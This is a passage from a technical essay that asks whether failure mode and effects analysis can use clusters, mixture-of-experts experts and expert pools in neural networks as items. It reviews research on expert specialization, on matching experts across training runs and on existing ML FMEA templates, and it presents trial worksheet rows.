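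The experts did not keep to their assigned subjects. Without load balancing, the router relied heavily on the mathematics expert and hardly used the code expert. With load balancing, the code expert became the most used for both code and mathematics. An engineer who relied on the original assignments would therefore overlook the effect on mathematics of losing the code expert. In shorter runs, balancing raised the score on a coding test from 19.5 to 27.4 but lowered the GSM8K score from 34.6 to 29.8. Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude that specialization "partially remains", but they base this on which experts the router chose, not on removing any.

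Before the researchers combined the experts, training one copy on mathematics had already nearly doubled its score on the coding test, from 12.8 to 25.0. Separating training data by subject therefore doesn't necessarily separate the skills a model learns from it.

#### One expert for each data set

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) enforces the boundary more strictly. It starts with a model trained on public text, and each owner of a private data set trains one new expert alongside a frozen copy of the public expert. The attention layers are also frozen, so training on the private data changes only the new expert and its row in the router. Anyone can then combine the experts without joint training on the private data sets.

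This design allows an unusually exact entry in the function column: the expert contains everything the model learned from one data set. Removing the expert and its router row removes that data set's influence, as long as nobody has trained other weights on the data. Neither EMO nor REX can guarantee this. But the entry gives only the source of the expert's knowledge and doesn't specify what the expert should do with it.

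When Shi, Bhagia and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. But the public model, trained without the news collection, already scored 76.0 on writing news, compared with 80.7 for the full combination, so the news expert is not the only source of that ability. For mathematics, the scores were 8.2 and 48.5, so removing the mathematics expert would better show how much the model depends on an expert.

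The frozen public expert also acts as a common interface, much as a shared connector drawing lets different suppliers make parts that fit together. In a smaller version with four experts, training each one without the public expert lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8.

#### An expert for safety

In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) assign experts to skills instead of data sets. They start with a seven-billion-parameter chatbot and add experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The table shows scores as they add one expert at a time.

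| Experts added | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Mathematics | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
| + code | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| + tool use | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| + safety | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

Of the experts discussed here, the safety expert has the most usable designed function. Its training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. An analyst could turn this into two failure modes, answering a harmful request and refusing a harmless one, and set a limit for each. Neither limit would apply to the expert alone, because the tests measure the behaviour of the whole model.

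Adding the mathematics expert also raised the safety score by 18 points, before the safety expert was added, perhaps because the mathematics expert's training included general examples of following instructions. Without the safety expert, the model still scored 74.9, so losing that expert might make refusals less reliable without ending them. The table isn't a direct test of this, because Morrison and colleagues retrained the router for each combination. A model that lost an expert while running would still use the router trained with that expert.

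### Parts that every pool uses

A worksheet with one row for each pool or expert would leave out the parts that serve all of them. In EMO, these include the attention layers, the router and the shared expert. FlexOlmo's experts all depend on the same attention layers, and its router often sends tokens to the public expert whatever the subject. If one of these shared parts fails, several pools or experts can fail together, which reliability engineers call a common cause failure.

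Morrison and colleagues found that freezing the shared parts, as FlexOlmo does, made the experts much worse at learning new behaviour after the main training. They therefore updated the attention layers while training the mathematics and code experts with reinforcement learning, then averaged the resulting versions of those layers. Some of what the mathematics expert learned may now be in layers that the safety expert also uses. A fault in those layers could affect refusals even if the safety expert is unchanged.

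Shared layers limit how far an analyst can treat pools as backups. Two mathematics pools with no routed experts in common would still share their attention layers, so a fault in attention could disable both. The analyst would need separate rows for the shared parts, listing effects on every subject that depends on them. These rows would probably have the highest severity ratings and the least specific descriptions of function.

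### Making single experts readable

Some designs try to make each expert understandable by itself. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), Ternovtsii and Bilak give each expert an anchor, a learned list of numbers, and score the expert by how closely the token's hidden state points in the same direction:

score = τ × cos(hidden state, anchor)

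Here τ is a learned number that controls how strongly the router favours the closest anchors. An analyst can see which tokens lie near an anchor and therefore why the router chose an expert. In one sentence about a film, the word "film" went mainly to an expert whose most typical tokens included "film" and "movie". But "1995" went mainly to one whose typical tokens were "Tri", "cost" and "red", which do very little to explain the router's choice.

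The anchors make routing easier to inspect but don't make the experts more specialized. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained matching models with anchors and with ordinary routers, and had three language models rate how coherent each expert's tokens were. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of router. The language models classed 44% to 54% of the experts as specializing in syntax, such as punctuation or word endings, and 18% to 37% as specializing in topics. The anchors could help fill in the cause column when a token goes to the wrong expert. They help little with the function column, because the calculation inside each expert remains opaque and Ternovtsii and Bilak didn't remove any experts to see what the model lost.

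#### Experts that write in one direction

In a second paper, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), Ternovtsii and Bilak simplify the experts themselves. Each one calculates

output = u × SiLU(v · h)

where h is the token's hidden state and v and u are the expert's two lists of weights. The product v · h is a single number that measures how far the hidden state points along v. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. If v · h is 2, the output is 1.76 × u. Other inputs change the size of the output and sometimes its sign, but it always lies along u. Comparing u with the model's vocabulary therefore shows which words the expert makes more likely.

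In the paper's own count of 8,192 experts, about 15% clearly promote words from a single category and 65% are moderately polysemantic, even though the paper calls these experts monosemantic by construction. An expert that writes in only one direction can still promote several unrelated kinds of words if that direction favours them all.

Ternovtsii and Bilak then blocked single experts and measured how the probability of words in the expert's category changed:

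| Expert's category | Change when blocked |
|---|---|
| Time ("before", "after") | −33.7% |
| Places | −23.2% |
| Numbers | 0.0% |
| Linking words ("moreover") | −0.4% |

The first two rows are close to usable entries in the effect column. Blocking random experts had no effect, but this is a weak comparison because the model uses only about 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer for each token, so a random expert is usually inactive. A fairer control would be to block another expert that the router had chosen. Inactivity also explains the last two rows, since the router rarely chose those experts on the test prompts.

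The researchers also tested the opposite failure, an expert that is active when it shouldn't be, listed in the military checklist as "premature operation". They shifted the router's position for each token towards the anchor of an expert for time words. Across 44 prompts, including unrelated ones such as the start of a recipe, the median probability of time words rose by 321%. But the shift changes every expert's score in the layer, so the result doesn't isolate one part. When they steered towards both time and places in the same layer, the increase for time words dropped from 567% to 41%.

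The models in these experiments have only 76 to 84 million parameters, and Ternovtsii and Bilak don't claim that the results carry over to larger ones. An analyst who gave every expert a row would need 8,192 rows for one of these models and could fill in a clear function for about 1,200.

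## Whether a module keeps its function

A worksheet row is useful only as long as it describes the same item. A brake pump is still the same part when a second analyst inspects it, the factory makes another one, the driver brakes harder, or a mechanic services the car. A module in a neural network may not remain the same when someone repeats the analysis, trains the network again from scratch, gives it a different input, or trains it further.

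### Repeating the analysis

The last step of spectral clustering groups neurons around randomly chosen starting points, so two runs on the same network can produce different clusters. Analysts usually try several starts and keep the best result. Filan and colleagues used 10 starts for most of their networks but needed 100 for the ImageNet models, where the clustering was less stable. More starts make the result more repeatable, but an analyst would still need to check that two runs group the same neurons together.

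The n-cut can't show whether a module keeps its function, because different divisions can have the same score. Suppose input neurons A and B both connect to output neurons C and D, and all four weights are 1. Pairing A with C and B with D gives an n-cut of 1, and so does pairing A with D and B with C. Two analysts could write different worksheets for this network, and neither division would be better than the other.

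The analyst also has to choose the number of clusters. In pruned networks trained on handwritten digits without dropout, the average share of connection weight leaving a cluster was 50% with four clusters, 65% with seven, 71% with ten and 74% with twelve. The share rises steadily, so it doesn't indicate a natural number of parts. Filan and colleagues found that their main conclusions held for all four numbers, but they compared scores and didn't compare which neurons were grouped together. An analyst who changed the number of clusters would have to replace the item column and redo every row.

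Designers of mixture-of-experts models make a similar choice before training. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) compares models trained on drawings with 5 and 23 active experts. With five, one expert handled faces and cats and another handled pencil-like objects. With 23, separate experts handled pencils at different angles and different ways of drawing a cat. An FMEA worksheet for the smaller model would therefore be of little use for the larger one.

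Even with a fixed boundary, the function an analyst writes down can depend on the test data. *Beyond Routing* (Tangtartharakul and Storrs, 2026) describes an expert that seemed to respond to deer when tested on images from the collection that supplied the training data. On a broader set of photographs, the same expert responded most strongly to grainy textures, which the deer pictures happened to share. An analyst who used only the first set of images could have wrongly recorded its function as "recognizes deer".

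Researchers can test repeatability directly by comparing which parts each analysis selects. Csordás and colleagues did this with their masks, which agreed closely. For EMO, Wang, Bhagia and Min compared two ways of choosing a pool of experts, one based on the router's probabilities and the other on Easy-EP, a pruning method that needs more computation. The pools performed about equally well, which is reassuring for someone who wants a smaller model but doesn't show that both methods chose the same experts.

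### Training the same design again

Failure data from one training run would help with another only if the analyst could tell which parts correspond, and the parts' index numbers don't show this. If a network's output is 2a + 3b, where a and b are the activities of its first and second neurons, an engineer can swap the neurons along with their weights and get 3b + 2a, which is the same output. An engineer can also swap experts without changing the output by swapping their rows in the router too, so expert 7 in one run might correspond to expert 90 in the next.

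In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove that if two layers always give the same output, their experts must match one to one. The proof applies to layers that use at least two experts per input and whose experts and router weights are sufficiently distinct. When the router uses only some of the experts, each matched pair has to agree only on inputs for which the router selects them. On other inputs, the two can behave completely differently.

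This matters for premature operation because two models could give identical answers in every test and still fail differently if something forced the router to choose the wrong expert. An analyst would have to test this failure separately in each model.

Separate training runs don't produce exactly the same function, so in practice researchers look for the closest match. Tran and colleagues do this in two steps:

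1. They compare every expert in one model with every expert in the other, and give each pair a cost that rises with the difference between their weights. The comparison ignores the order of the neurons inside an expert. Another version compares the experts' router weights instead.
2. They find the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost, using a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm.

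Suppose each model has two experts. Matching them in their original order gives a total mismatch of 5 + 6 = 11, and matching them crosswise gives 1 + 2 = 3, so the algorithm selects the crosswise pairing. It would also return a pairing if the mismatches were 50 and 51, so a match doesn't show that the experts have the same role.

Tran and colleagues tested their matches by averaging the weights of the two models in different proportions and checking whether the blends still worked. In image models with four experts, the chosen pairing ranked between second and fifth on average out of 24 possible pairings, and its blends did almost as well as those from the best pairing. If the matched experts had unrelated weights, averaging them would probably have damaged both.

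However, these models weren't trained separately from the start. Tran and colleagues replaced one or more feed-forward networks in a pretrained transformer with new experts, then trained only the new layers from different random seeds. The experts therefore learned within nearly the same network each time. If engineers retrained the whole model, the experts would receive different hidden states and might divide the work differently. The blending test also doesn't show what any expert does.

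#### Matching experts by what they do

Tangtartharakul and Storrs compared experts by their behaviour. They trained ten image models with 4 experts, ten with 8 and ten with 16, using different random seeds. They showed every expert the same 1,854 images and measured how much its responses to the two images in each pair differed. This gives each expert a list of about 1.7 million distances. Two experts with similar lists treat the same images as similar, even if the experts are numbered differently and their neurons are arranged differently.

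Grouping the experts from all ten runs by these lists worked best with two groups. One group responded most strongly to animals and other organic, irregular things, and the other to artificial objects with regular shapes. The same division was the main one in models with 8 and 16 experts. Finer preferences could vary between runs, even among experts with similar lists.

An analyst with a 16-expert model could therefore reuse two broad descriptions from an earlier run, but probably not 16 specific ones. The two groups may contain finer recurring roles, because the method for choosing the number of groups favours clearly separated groups. The models were also small, with about 46 million parameters each, and were trained only on images.

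*PRISM* (2026) reports recurring roles in another vision model, which learns from several existing models, called teachers. After matching experts across seeds with the Hungarian algorithm, it found that the pattern of which expert groups served which teachers was similar from seed to seed. The pattern was sharp in the early and middle layers and more mixed in the deepest one. Matching makes any two patterns look more alike, so a comparison with randomly generated patterns would help show how much of the similarity comes from training. These experts can also divide the work by teacher, an obvious split that ordinary text doesn't provide.

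#### Why similar averages are not enough

Ternovtsii and Bilak trained their semantic-anchor models from three random seeds and found little variation in how well the experts specialized. One of their measures, external purity, is the average similarity in meaning among an expert's 20 most typical tokens, as judged by a separate language model. Its average over experts was 0.362 with anchors (standard deviation across seeds 0.001) and 0.361 with an ordinary router (0.009). Ternovtsii and Bilak suggest that anchors make specialization patterns more stable.

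Even if the amount of specialization is stable across runs, the experts' roles could differ completely. Suppose one run produces a weather expert with a score of 0.4 and a months expert with 0.3, while another produces a law expert with 0.4 and a sports expert with 0.3. Both runs average 0.35, but they have no role in common. To show that roles recur, researchers would have to match experts across seeds and compare the tokens they process or the effects of removing them.

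Filan and colleagues trained five or ten networks in most settings and reported how the n-cuts of the weight clusters varied, but this doesn't show whether the same clusters formed each time. There is some reason to doubt that they did, because tiny groups of neurons separated from the rest in only some of the networks trained with an L₂ penalty.

An analyst should write a new worksheet for each training run until researchers have matched the module across runs. The exception is a module whose location the engineer fixes before training, as in gradient routing.

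### Changing the input

Within a single trained model, each expert keeps its number, but the work it receives can change, as the example of "apple" in everyday and programming text showed. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also studied longer passages, using 60 reasoning models' solutions to 30 problems from a mathematics competition. Each model answered every problem four times.

The 60 models seem only to have supplied the written solutions, which the researchers then ran through three mixture-of-experts models to compare expert use within each. The paper describes its result as expert overlap between different models, but experts are numbered separately in each model, so a direct comparison between models would mean little.

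Each solution is represented by the smallest set of experts that together handled 80% of the routing. The overlap between two solutions is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. If one solution mainly uses experts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another uses 1, 2, 3 and 5, they share three of five experts, an overlap of 60%.

Solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60%, as did solutions to different problems by the same model. Two attempts at the same problem by the same model overlapped much more. The way a solution is written therefore seems to affect routing about as much as the problem does.

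The 60% figure is hard to interpret alone, because it depends on how many experts are in each set. If 80% of the routing involved 24 of a layer's 32 experts, two random sets of that size would share 18 experts on average and overlap by about 18/30, or 60%. All the problems were mathematical, so the result doesn't rule out experts that specialize in mathematics as a whole. But it counts against narrower entries in the function column, such as "solves geometry problems", unless someone has tested them on solutions by several writers.

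#### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Routing can also change between the prompt and the answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave the model Ling-mini three pairs of requests. One pair asked about different concepts in the same style, another asked for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and the third asked for solutions in different languages. Within each pair, the model used nearly the same experts while reading the prompts. Once it began answering, its expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. The researchers couldn't predict from the prompt alone which would happen.

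The later layers of gpt-oss-20b show how this could mislead an analyst. They used almost identical experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon. When researchers kept only the 12 of 32 experts that a single paragraph used most in each of the last two layers, the prediction error on prompts rose by less than 10%. The error rose substantially when the text also included answers.

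An analyst who ran lesion tests only on prompts would record a "negligible" effect for experts that the model needs when it answers. The analyst should treat reading and answering as separate operating modes in the worksheet and test each module in both.

The extreme similarity in gpt-oss-20b may arise because its answers begin with the same few tokens whatever the question. The researchers suspect that its late layers prepare these tokens while the model processes the prompt. They found no comparable effect in an ERNIE model that doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, so an analyst can't assume that two models need the same list of failure modes.

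#### Which parts vary least

The router's first choice of expert is less sensitive to small changes in a token's hidden state than its lower-ranked choices are. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the 1,200 of 2,048 directions in which the hidden states of 50,000 tokens varied most. The first-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked one changed for more than 40% of tokens. A function defined from the tokens for which an expert ranks first is therefore likely to be more stable than one defined from all the tokens it receives, but it leaves out much of what the expert does.

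Sets of neurons can also be fairly stable within one subject. Zhou and colleagues found that most neurons with a clear preference for one kind of text kept it on new samples. But the sets changed with the format of the task, so a new format would require another check even if the subject stayed the same.

A drop in the router's confidence might indicate that an input is outside the conditions the worksheet covers. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed the tokens in ordinary text, the highest probability the router assigned fell on average. However, scrambled text is easy to recognize, and an unusual but well-written request might not have the same effect.

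### Training the model further

Routing may settle early in pretraining, a model's first long training phase, as OpenMoE's developers reported in 2024. Zhou and colleagues took saved versions of models from three families and ranked neurons and whole experts by how much they contributed to each kind of text. They then compared each ranking with the one from the next saved version.

Rank correlation measures how much a ranking changes and is 1 if the order stays the same. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five neurons lowers it to 0.9. During pretraining, the median correlations for neurons ranged from 0.842 to 0.939, while the rankings of whole experts were more stable. An expert can therefore stay important for medical text while different neurons inside it become important. An analyst who monitored only the experts could miss this change.

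During post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant, the median correlations for neurons between neighbouring versions were 0.997 to 0.998. This suggests that post-training might invalidate less of a worksheet than further pretraining would, though small changes could accumulate across versions. The ranking also measures how much a neuron contributes, not what it contributes. A neuron could stay equally important to responses about poisons while post-training changed its effect from helping the model answer to helping it refuse.

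A change in the training objective can reorganize experts even late in training. When Wang, Bhagia and Min applied EMO's pool rule to a standard model only in the final phase of training, keeping 32 experts lowered its MMLU score by 3.5 points, compared with about 10 points without the rule. That phase added about 5% to the training, but it changed how well a small group of experts could work alone, so an analyst would have to redo any FMEA rows based on such groups.

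#### Retraining a pool and putting it back

A mechanic can remove an ordinary component, repair it and put it back. Wang, Bhagia and Min tried something similar with EMO. They extracted a pool of 32 experts, trained it further, and replaced the originals in the full model with the retrained experts. The full model improved but did worse than the retrained pool by itself.

Further training improves the pools themselves. It raised a 32-expert pool's GSM8K score from 11.7% to 27.5%, close to the 27.8% the full model reached after the same kind of training. The loss seems to come from putting the experts back. This may be because the full model's router can send tokens to experts outside the retrained pool, or because the experts adapted to changes in the attention layers or router that weren't carried over with them.

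Wang, Bhagia and Min call this a preliminary test. They don't report how replacing a pool's experts affects other subjects, which is the most important missing result for a failure analysis. If pools overlapped at random, replacing 32 of 128 experts would change about a quarter of the experts in every other pool. An engineer who repaired the mathematics pool could therefore introduce a fault in history or law. The analyst would have to redo the row for the retrained pool, recheck the row for every pool that shares an expert with it, and repeat the tests of the full model.

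## Existing failure analyses of machine learning, and a trial worksheet for modules

Engineers already use FMEA and similar methods on machine learning, but the items they analyze are usually larger than a module: a step in the development process, a learned component in a car, or a whole application. Items of this size have functions that someone chose in advance, but the resulting worksheet does not cover the inside of the network.

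### Development steps as items

*Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) adapts process FMEA, which car makers use on their production lines. Most of the team works at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. The items it analyzes are eleven steps: collecting data requests; collecting, ingesting, validating and preprocessing the data; training, tuning, analyzing, deploying and validating the model; and analyzing feedback from its use. Each step's name contains a verb and a noun, so it also serves as a basic statement of the step's function.

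Their template comes with failure modes, causes and remedies already filled in. One of its rows reads:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Preprocess data |
| Guide word | Missing |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data preprocessing |
| Cause | Poor handling of missing values |
| Best practice | Standardize data cleaning procedures |
| Severity, occurrence, detection | For the team to rate |

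Analysts use a guide word to think of a way the step could go wrong. In the example rows for preprocessing, "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" all lead to the same failure mode, which has no threshold, so two analysts could easily disagree about whether a particular data set was preprocessed enough. But these rows have an advantage over any row for a discovered module, because a team decides beforehand what preprocessing should achieve and can repeat it if it goes wrong.

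Some of the remedies only loosely match the causes they are meant to address. For incorrectly scaled data, the template recommends automating the creation of new features, which wouldn't obviously correct the scaling. Schmitt and colleagues say they have not yet demonstrated the method's benefits on a real project.

A process FMEA can record causes that would be hard to find by inspecting a network. For example, an engineer can record that a truck's vision system was trained without images of snow because the request for winter data went out too late. The worksheet can't show how the missing data affects the trained network, or which weights an engineer should change. The template also includes a precaution against letting a deployed model go on learning, since this could introduce behaviour that nobody has validated. Continued learning could also make a worksheet for the model's modules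 out of date.

Safety standards also focus on the process. According to Schmitt and colleagues, ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, calls for developers to look for shortcomings in how they specify machine learning and to analyze the training process. UL 4600, for autonomous products, calls for acceptable training data and for models that tolerate variation in their data. ISO TR 5469 lists FMEA "at the process level" but gives little guidance on how to do it. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, calls for analyses to ensure that developers work rigorously throughout the pipeline, although Schmitt's team worked from a version still in development. None of the requirements they describe covers failure analysis of parts inside a network.

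### A learned component as one item

*Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a finished component instead. Its example is a cruise control that reads speed limit signs and adjusts the car's speed. Drivers have complained that such systems brake harshly after misreading a sign, or miss a sign and exceed the speed limit.

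The AI component receives camera images and reports the speed limit and the distance to where it starts. Campean and colleagues treat it as a black box and go through the seven kinds of failure in the car industry's FMEA handbook. A function can be missing, partial, intermittent or unintended. It can also weaken over time, exceed an acceptable limit or happen too late. They add an eighth kind, a function that happens too early, so that analysts remember to consider it.

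The failure modes that apply depend on the type of output. Distance is continuous, so the component can exceed its function by reporting 80 metres when the true figure is 50. The speed limit comes from a fixed set of values, and Campean and colleagues count any wrong value as a partial function. The two outputs can also fail separately, since the component can report the wrong limit at the right distance. Processing time also matters because the component has to finish with one image before the next arrives.

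This analysis depends on measuring each failure in the same unit as the function. A distance has an obvious unit, but for a module that "handles trucks", someone must first decide whether to measure its activity, its effect on the truck score or the network's final accuracy.

Campean and colleagues also divide the component's task into smaller functions, such as detecting a sign, classifying it and tracking it from one image to the next. They treat a failure of any of these functions as a possible cause of the whole component failing. This divides the task rather than the network's weights, so an analyst can write "classify the sign" without knowing whether any group of neurons does only that.

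### Whole applications as items

Analyses of language models often set the boundary even wider. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen failure modes in three groups. Reasoning failures include invented facts and plans that loop forever. Input and context failures include malicious instructions hidden in a text. System and operational failures include calls to software tools that don't exist, and a loss of accuracy after a company switches to a weaker model to cut costs.

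Vinay concludes that the failures in the taxonomy are "not model failures but system failures". Yet the taxonomy attributes the reasoning group to errors inside the model that can occur even when the prompt is correct. It doesn't identify which part of the model an analyst should examine for that group.

Other failures have causes outside the model, so looking inside it would not help. When a conversation grows too long, the application may drop its earliest messages, and the model then behaves as if the user had never given the instructions in them, because that text is missing from the network's input.

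In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) present what they call an AI-FMEA, with a table of twelve failure modes and the causes, warning signs and controls for each. For unsupported statements, the warning signs include missing citations and the controls include checking sources. The table assigns each failure mode to one or more of four levels: technical components, the loop in which an AI agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and networks of agents and their governance. It has no column for a specific item or its function. The whole model is one of the technical components, so a fault in one expert and a fault spread over every layer would get the same entry.

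### Early attempts to look inside

No published FMEA appears to use clusters, experts or expert pools as its items. The nearest precedent is early work by Kurd and Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, they argue that an ordinary network's behaviour is spread across its weights, which hinders hazard analysis. They suggest that modular networks might help by making it easier to describe meaningfully what a network's parameters do.

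Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007), in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, list four kinds of fault inside a network: a parameter with the wrong value, an unsuitable structure, neurons that are active when they shouldn't be or inactive when they should be, and faulty connections. The list could almost serve as a failure mode column, except that an analyst needs some way to tell which value is wrong. Their solution is a "hybrid" network that begins as a set of written rules:

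1. Experts write if-then rules for the task.
2. Analysts examine how each rule could lead to a hazard, and add rules to prevent it.
3. A program converts the rules into neurons, connections and weights.
4. Training refines the rules and adds new ones.
5. Between rounds of training, another program extracts the current rules so that analysts can check and correct them.
6. Before the network goes into use, analysts decide which further changes to the rules are safe, and limit later learning to those.

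In the last step, analysts consider the effect of learning adding, removing or inverting a condition in a rule. Suppose a rule for an engine says "if the temperature is high and the fuel flow is high, reduce the flow". Removing the first condition would also reduce the flow to a cold engine. Inverting it would reduce the flow to a cold engine and leave a hot one running at high flow. Each altered rule is a failure mode with a definite effect, and the original rule is a function that someone designed before training. In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) applied a related network to jet engines, using constraints to deal with the failure modes they had identified.

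This is much closer to a worksheet for internal parts than anything in the later analyses. It works because experts can write useful rules for an engine and a program can recover readable rules after training. But nobody can write most of the rules for predicting the next word of a text. Rules that emerge during training are also discovered functions, which become requirements only when an analyst approves them.

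*When Neurons Fail* (2017) uses an even smaller item, the single neuron. It treats a network as a distributed system whose neurons can fail independently, and calculates how many faulty ones a feed-forward network can tolerate without further training. The analysis doesn't depend on what any neuron is for, because a neuron can count as faulty whenever it departs from the calculation that the trained network specifies. This definition suits a damaged chip, but it would reveal no fault in a network that had learned to misread road signs, since every neuron would be doing the specified calculation.

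### Three trial rows

The three rows below are illustrative and don't come from any published FMEA. They use the brake pump's columns for a cluster from the CIFAR-10 network that Golechha and colleagues trained for modularity, an expert in the standard mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, and an EMO pool for school arithmetic. "Empty" means the published results don't provide an entry.

| Column | Truck cluster | LaTeX expert | Arithmetic pool |
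|---|---|---|---|
| Item | One cluster of neurons | Expert 17 in layer 15 | 32 experts in each layer, chosen using GSM8K questions |
| Function | Recognize trucks (no limit) | Close LaTeX brackets (no limit) | Solve at least 10% of GSM8K problems without the other experts |
| Failure mode | Does not recognize a truck | Does not promote a closing bracket, or promotes one too early | Solves fewer than 10% |
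| Cause | Empty | Empty | Pool contains too few experts |
| Effect | Network mislabels trucks | Empty | Plausible wrong answers (one example); effect on the full model unknown |
| Severity | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Occurrence | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Detection | Run the cluster alone on labelled trucks | LaTeX reports an unclosed bracket | Repeat the GSM8K test |

No row has a risk priority number. Severity depends on where the network is used, so the missing severity ratings don't indicate a flaw in the modules. Mislabelling a truck matters far more in a self-driving car than in a photo album. The missing occurrence ratings are a more serious gap, because supplying them would require counting failures of the module itself.

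#### The truck cluster

The item entry is firm because the researchers set the cluster's boundary before training. The effect entry comes from switching the cluster off, which also supports the function entry. To add premature operation as a second failure mode, an analyst would need to know what happens when the cluster becomes strongly active on a photograph of a ship, and nobody has reported that.

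The intact network's accuracy on trucks can't fill the occurrence cell, because it doesn't show how many of the misses began in the truck cluster. The cause cell is empty because smaller circuits narrow the search for a cause without identifying one.

An analyst should also repeat the tests before relying on this row. Golechha withdrew the preprint of the first paper on the method, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, in July 2025, and the later paper no longer claims that the special training makes clusters specialize.

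#### The LaTeX expert

The item is again clear, because the designers built the expert as a separate part. The function entry is much weaker, because it comes from the passages where the expert had its strongest effects and may leave out most of its ordinary work. Herbst and colleagues tested whether labels predicted how experts behaved on new sentences, but only in layers 4, 9 and 14, which don't include this expert. They advise readers to treat such labels as "tentative summaries".

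The failure mode entry just negates the label. For the entry to be reliable, someone would first have to confirm the label and set a limit, such as the minimum amount by which the expert must raise the probability of a closing bracket.

The effect cell stays empty because nobody has reported removing this expert. OLMoE numbers its 16 layers from 0, so layer 15 is the last, and no later layer can make up for a missing contribution. But earlier layers may already have made the bracket very likely, or the seven other experts processing the same token may promote it too. In either case, users would see no change if this expert were lost.

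A program can easily detect a fault in the text by counting brackets, but the count would not show whether this expert, the router or an earlier layer caused it.

#### The arithmetic pool

Even the item entry for the pool needs an explanation of how to choose the experts. Wang and colleagues suggest that modularity could lead to more "debuggable components", and their results do support one entry in the cause column, too few experts. A pool of 32 experts solves 11.7% of the problems, while a pool of eight solves 6.9% and therefore fails the requirement.

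The 10% limit is invented for this row. The full model solves only 12% of these problems, so a higher limit, such as 50%, would make the pool count as faulty from the start. With the 10% limit, the pool passes while getting almost nine problems in ten wrong, a failure rate no car maker would accept in a brake pump. The requirement can therefore test whether a small pool retains the full model's ability, but not whether that ability is good enough to use.

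The effect entry is based on the eight-expert pool's answer to the question about car washes. It describes how a pool performs alone, not what the full model would lose without it. Occurrence would be easier to estimate, by selecting many pools using different sample questions and counting how often one falls below the limit.

### Harm when no part has failed

More experiments could fill many of the empty cells, but a complete worksheet would still be based on the assumption that harm begins with a failed part. In a counterexample from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an old procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong, although no component seems to have failed by itself.

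Modules could combine in the same way. Suppose a chatbot has one pool of experts for chemistry and another for writing clear instructions, and a user asks how to make a poison. The first pool supplies accurate chemistry and the second turns it into simple steps. Both pools work as intended, but the answer could help to kill someone.

The objection is stronger for modules with only discovered functions, because if a module's function is whatever training made it do, it can hardly fail while the computer works properly. A language model trained on text that repeats a medical myth may repeat the myth even if every part helped to reduce the prediction error as intended. Tracing the problem backwards doesn't necessarily find a failed part either. According to Campean and colleagues, when a function receives a wrong input, car industry analysts should record the failure under the function before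 it. In a network, following this rule could lead an analyst from an expert in a late layer back through the earlier layers to an ordinary prompt.

Designed functions solve part of this problem. If engineers have made an expert responsible for refusing dangerous requests, the poison recipe does involve a failed part. This works only for harms that someone foresaw and assigned a part to prevent. It also doesn't help when two assigned functions conflict and both parts work as designed.

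#### Listing functions instead of parts

An FMEA by function avoids the objection because it counts a harmful answer as a failure whichever parts produced it, so the analyst doesn't need to find a faulty expert first. The poison recipe violates the requirement to refuse, and the myth violates a requirement to give correct medical information.

This is a good reply, but making it means conceding that an FMEA can do without modules. The reply also works better for some systems than for others. The speed limit component can report only a limited set of values and a distance, so analysts can consider its possible errors fairly systematically. A chatbot can produce almost any text. Writing "unintended function" in its worksheet reminds analysts to look for unexpected behaviour but doesn't identify it. When they do find some, they may still have nothing more specific than the training data to enter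 in the cause column.

#### Using an incomplete parts list

A worksheet that covers only some modules can still find faults. If engineers reserve a removable part of a network for biology, they can test how much biological knowledge remains after removing it. They can detect a failed removal without understanding the rest of the network.

The weakness of this reply is that unlisted parts still operate. Kurd and colleagues also accept incompleteness, but in their "partial-but-safe" approach the network may perform only part of the desired task, provided that analysts have dealt with the hazards in that part. With an incomplete list of modules, the network performs the whole task although analysts have examined only part of the network. The listed rows can justify specific repairs, but they can't support a claim that the network is safe. Herbst and colleagues similarly warn against using interpretability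 alone as a safety guarantee.

#### Studying interactions

Other methods don't assume a failed part at all. The best known is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. It starts from the harm and works as follows:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including the commands and the feedback.
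3. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. They look for situations in which this could happen, including ones where every component works as designed.

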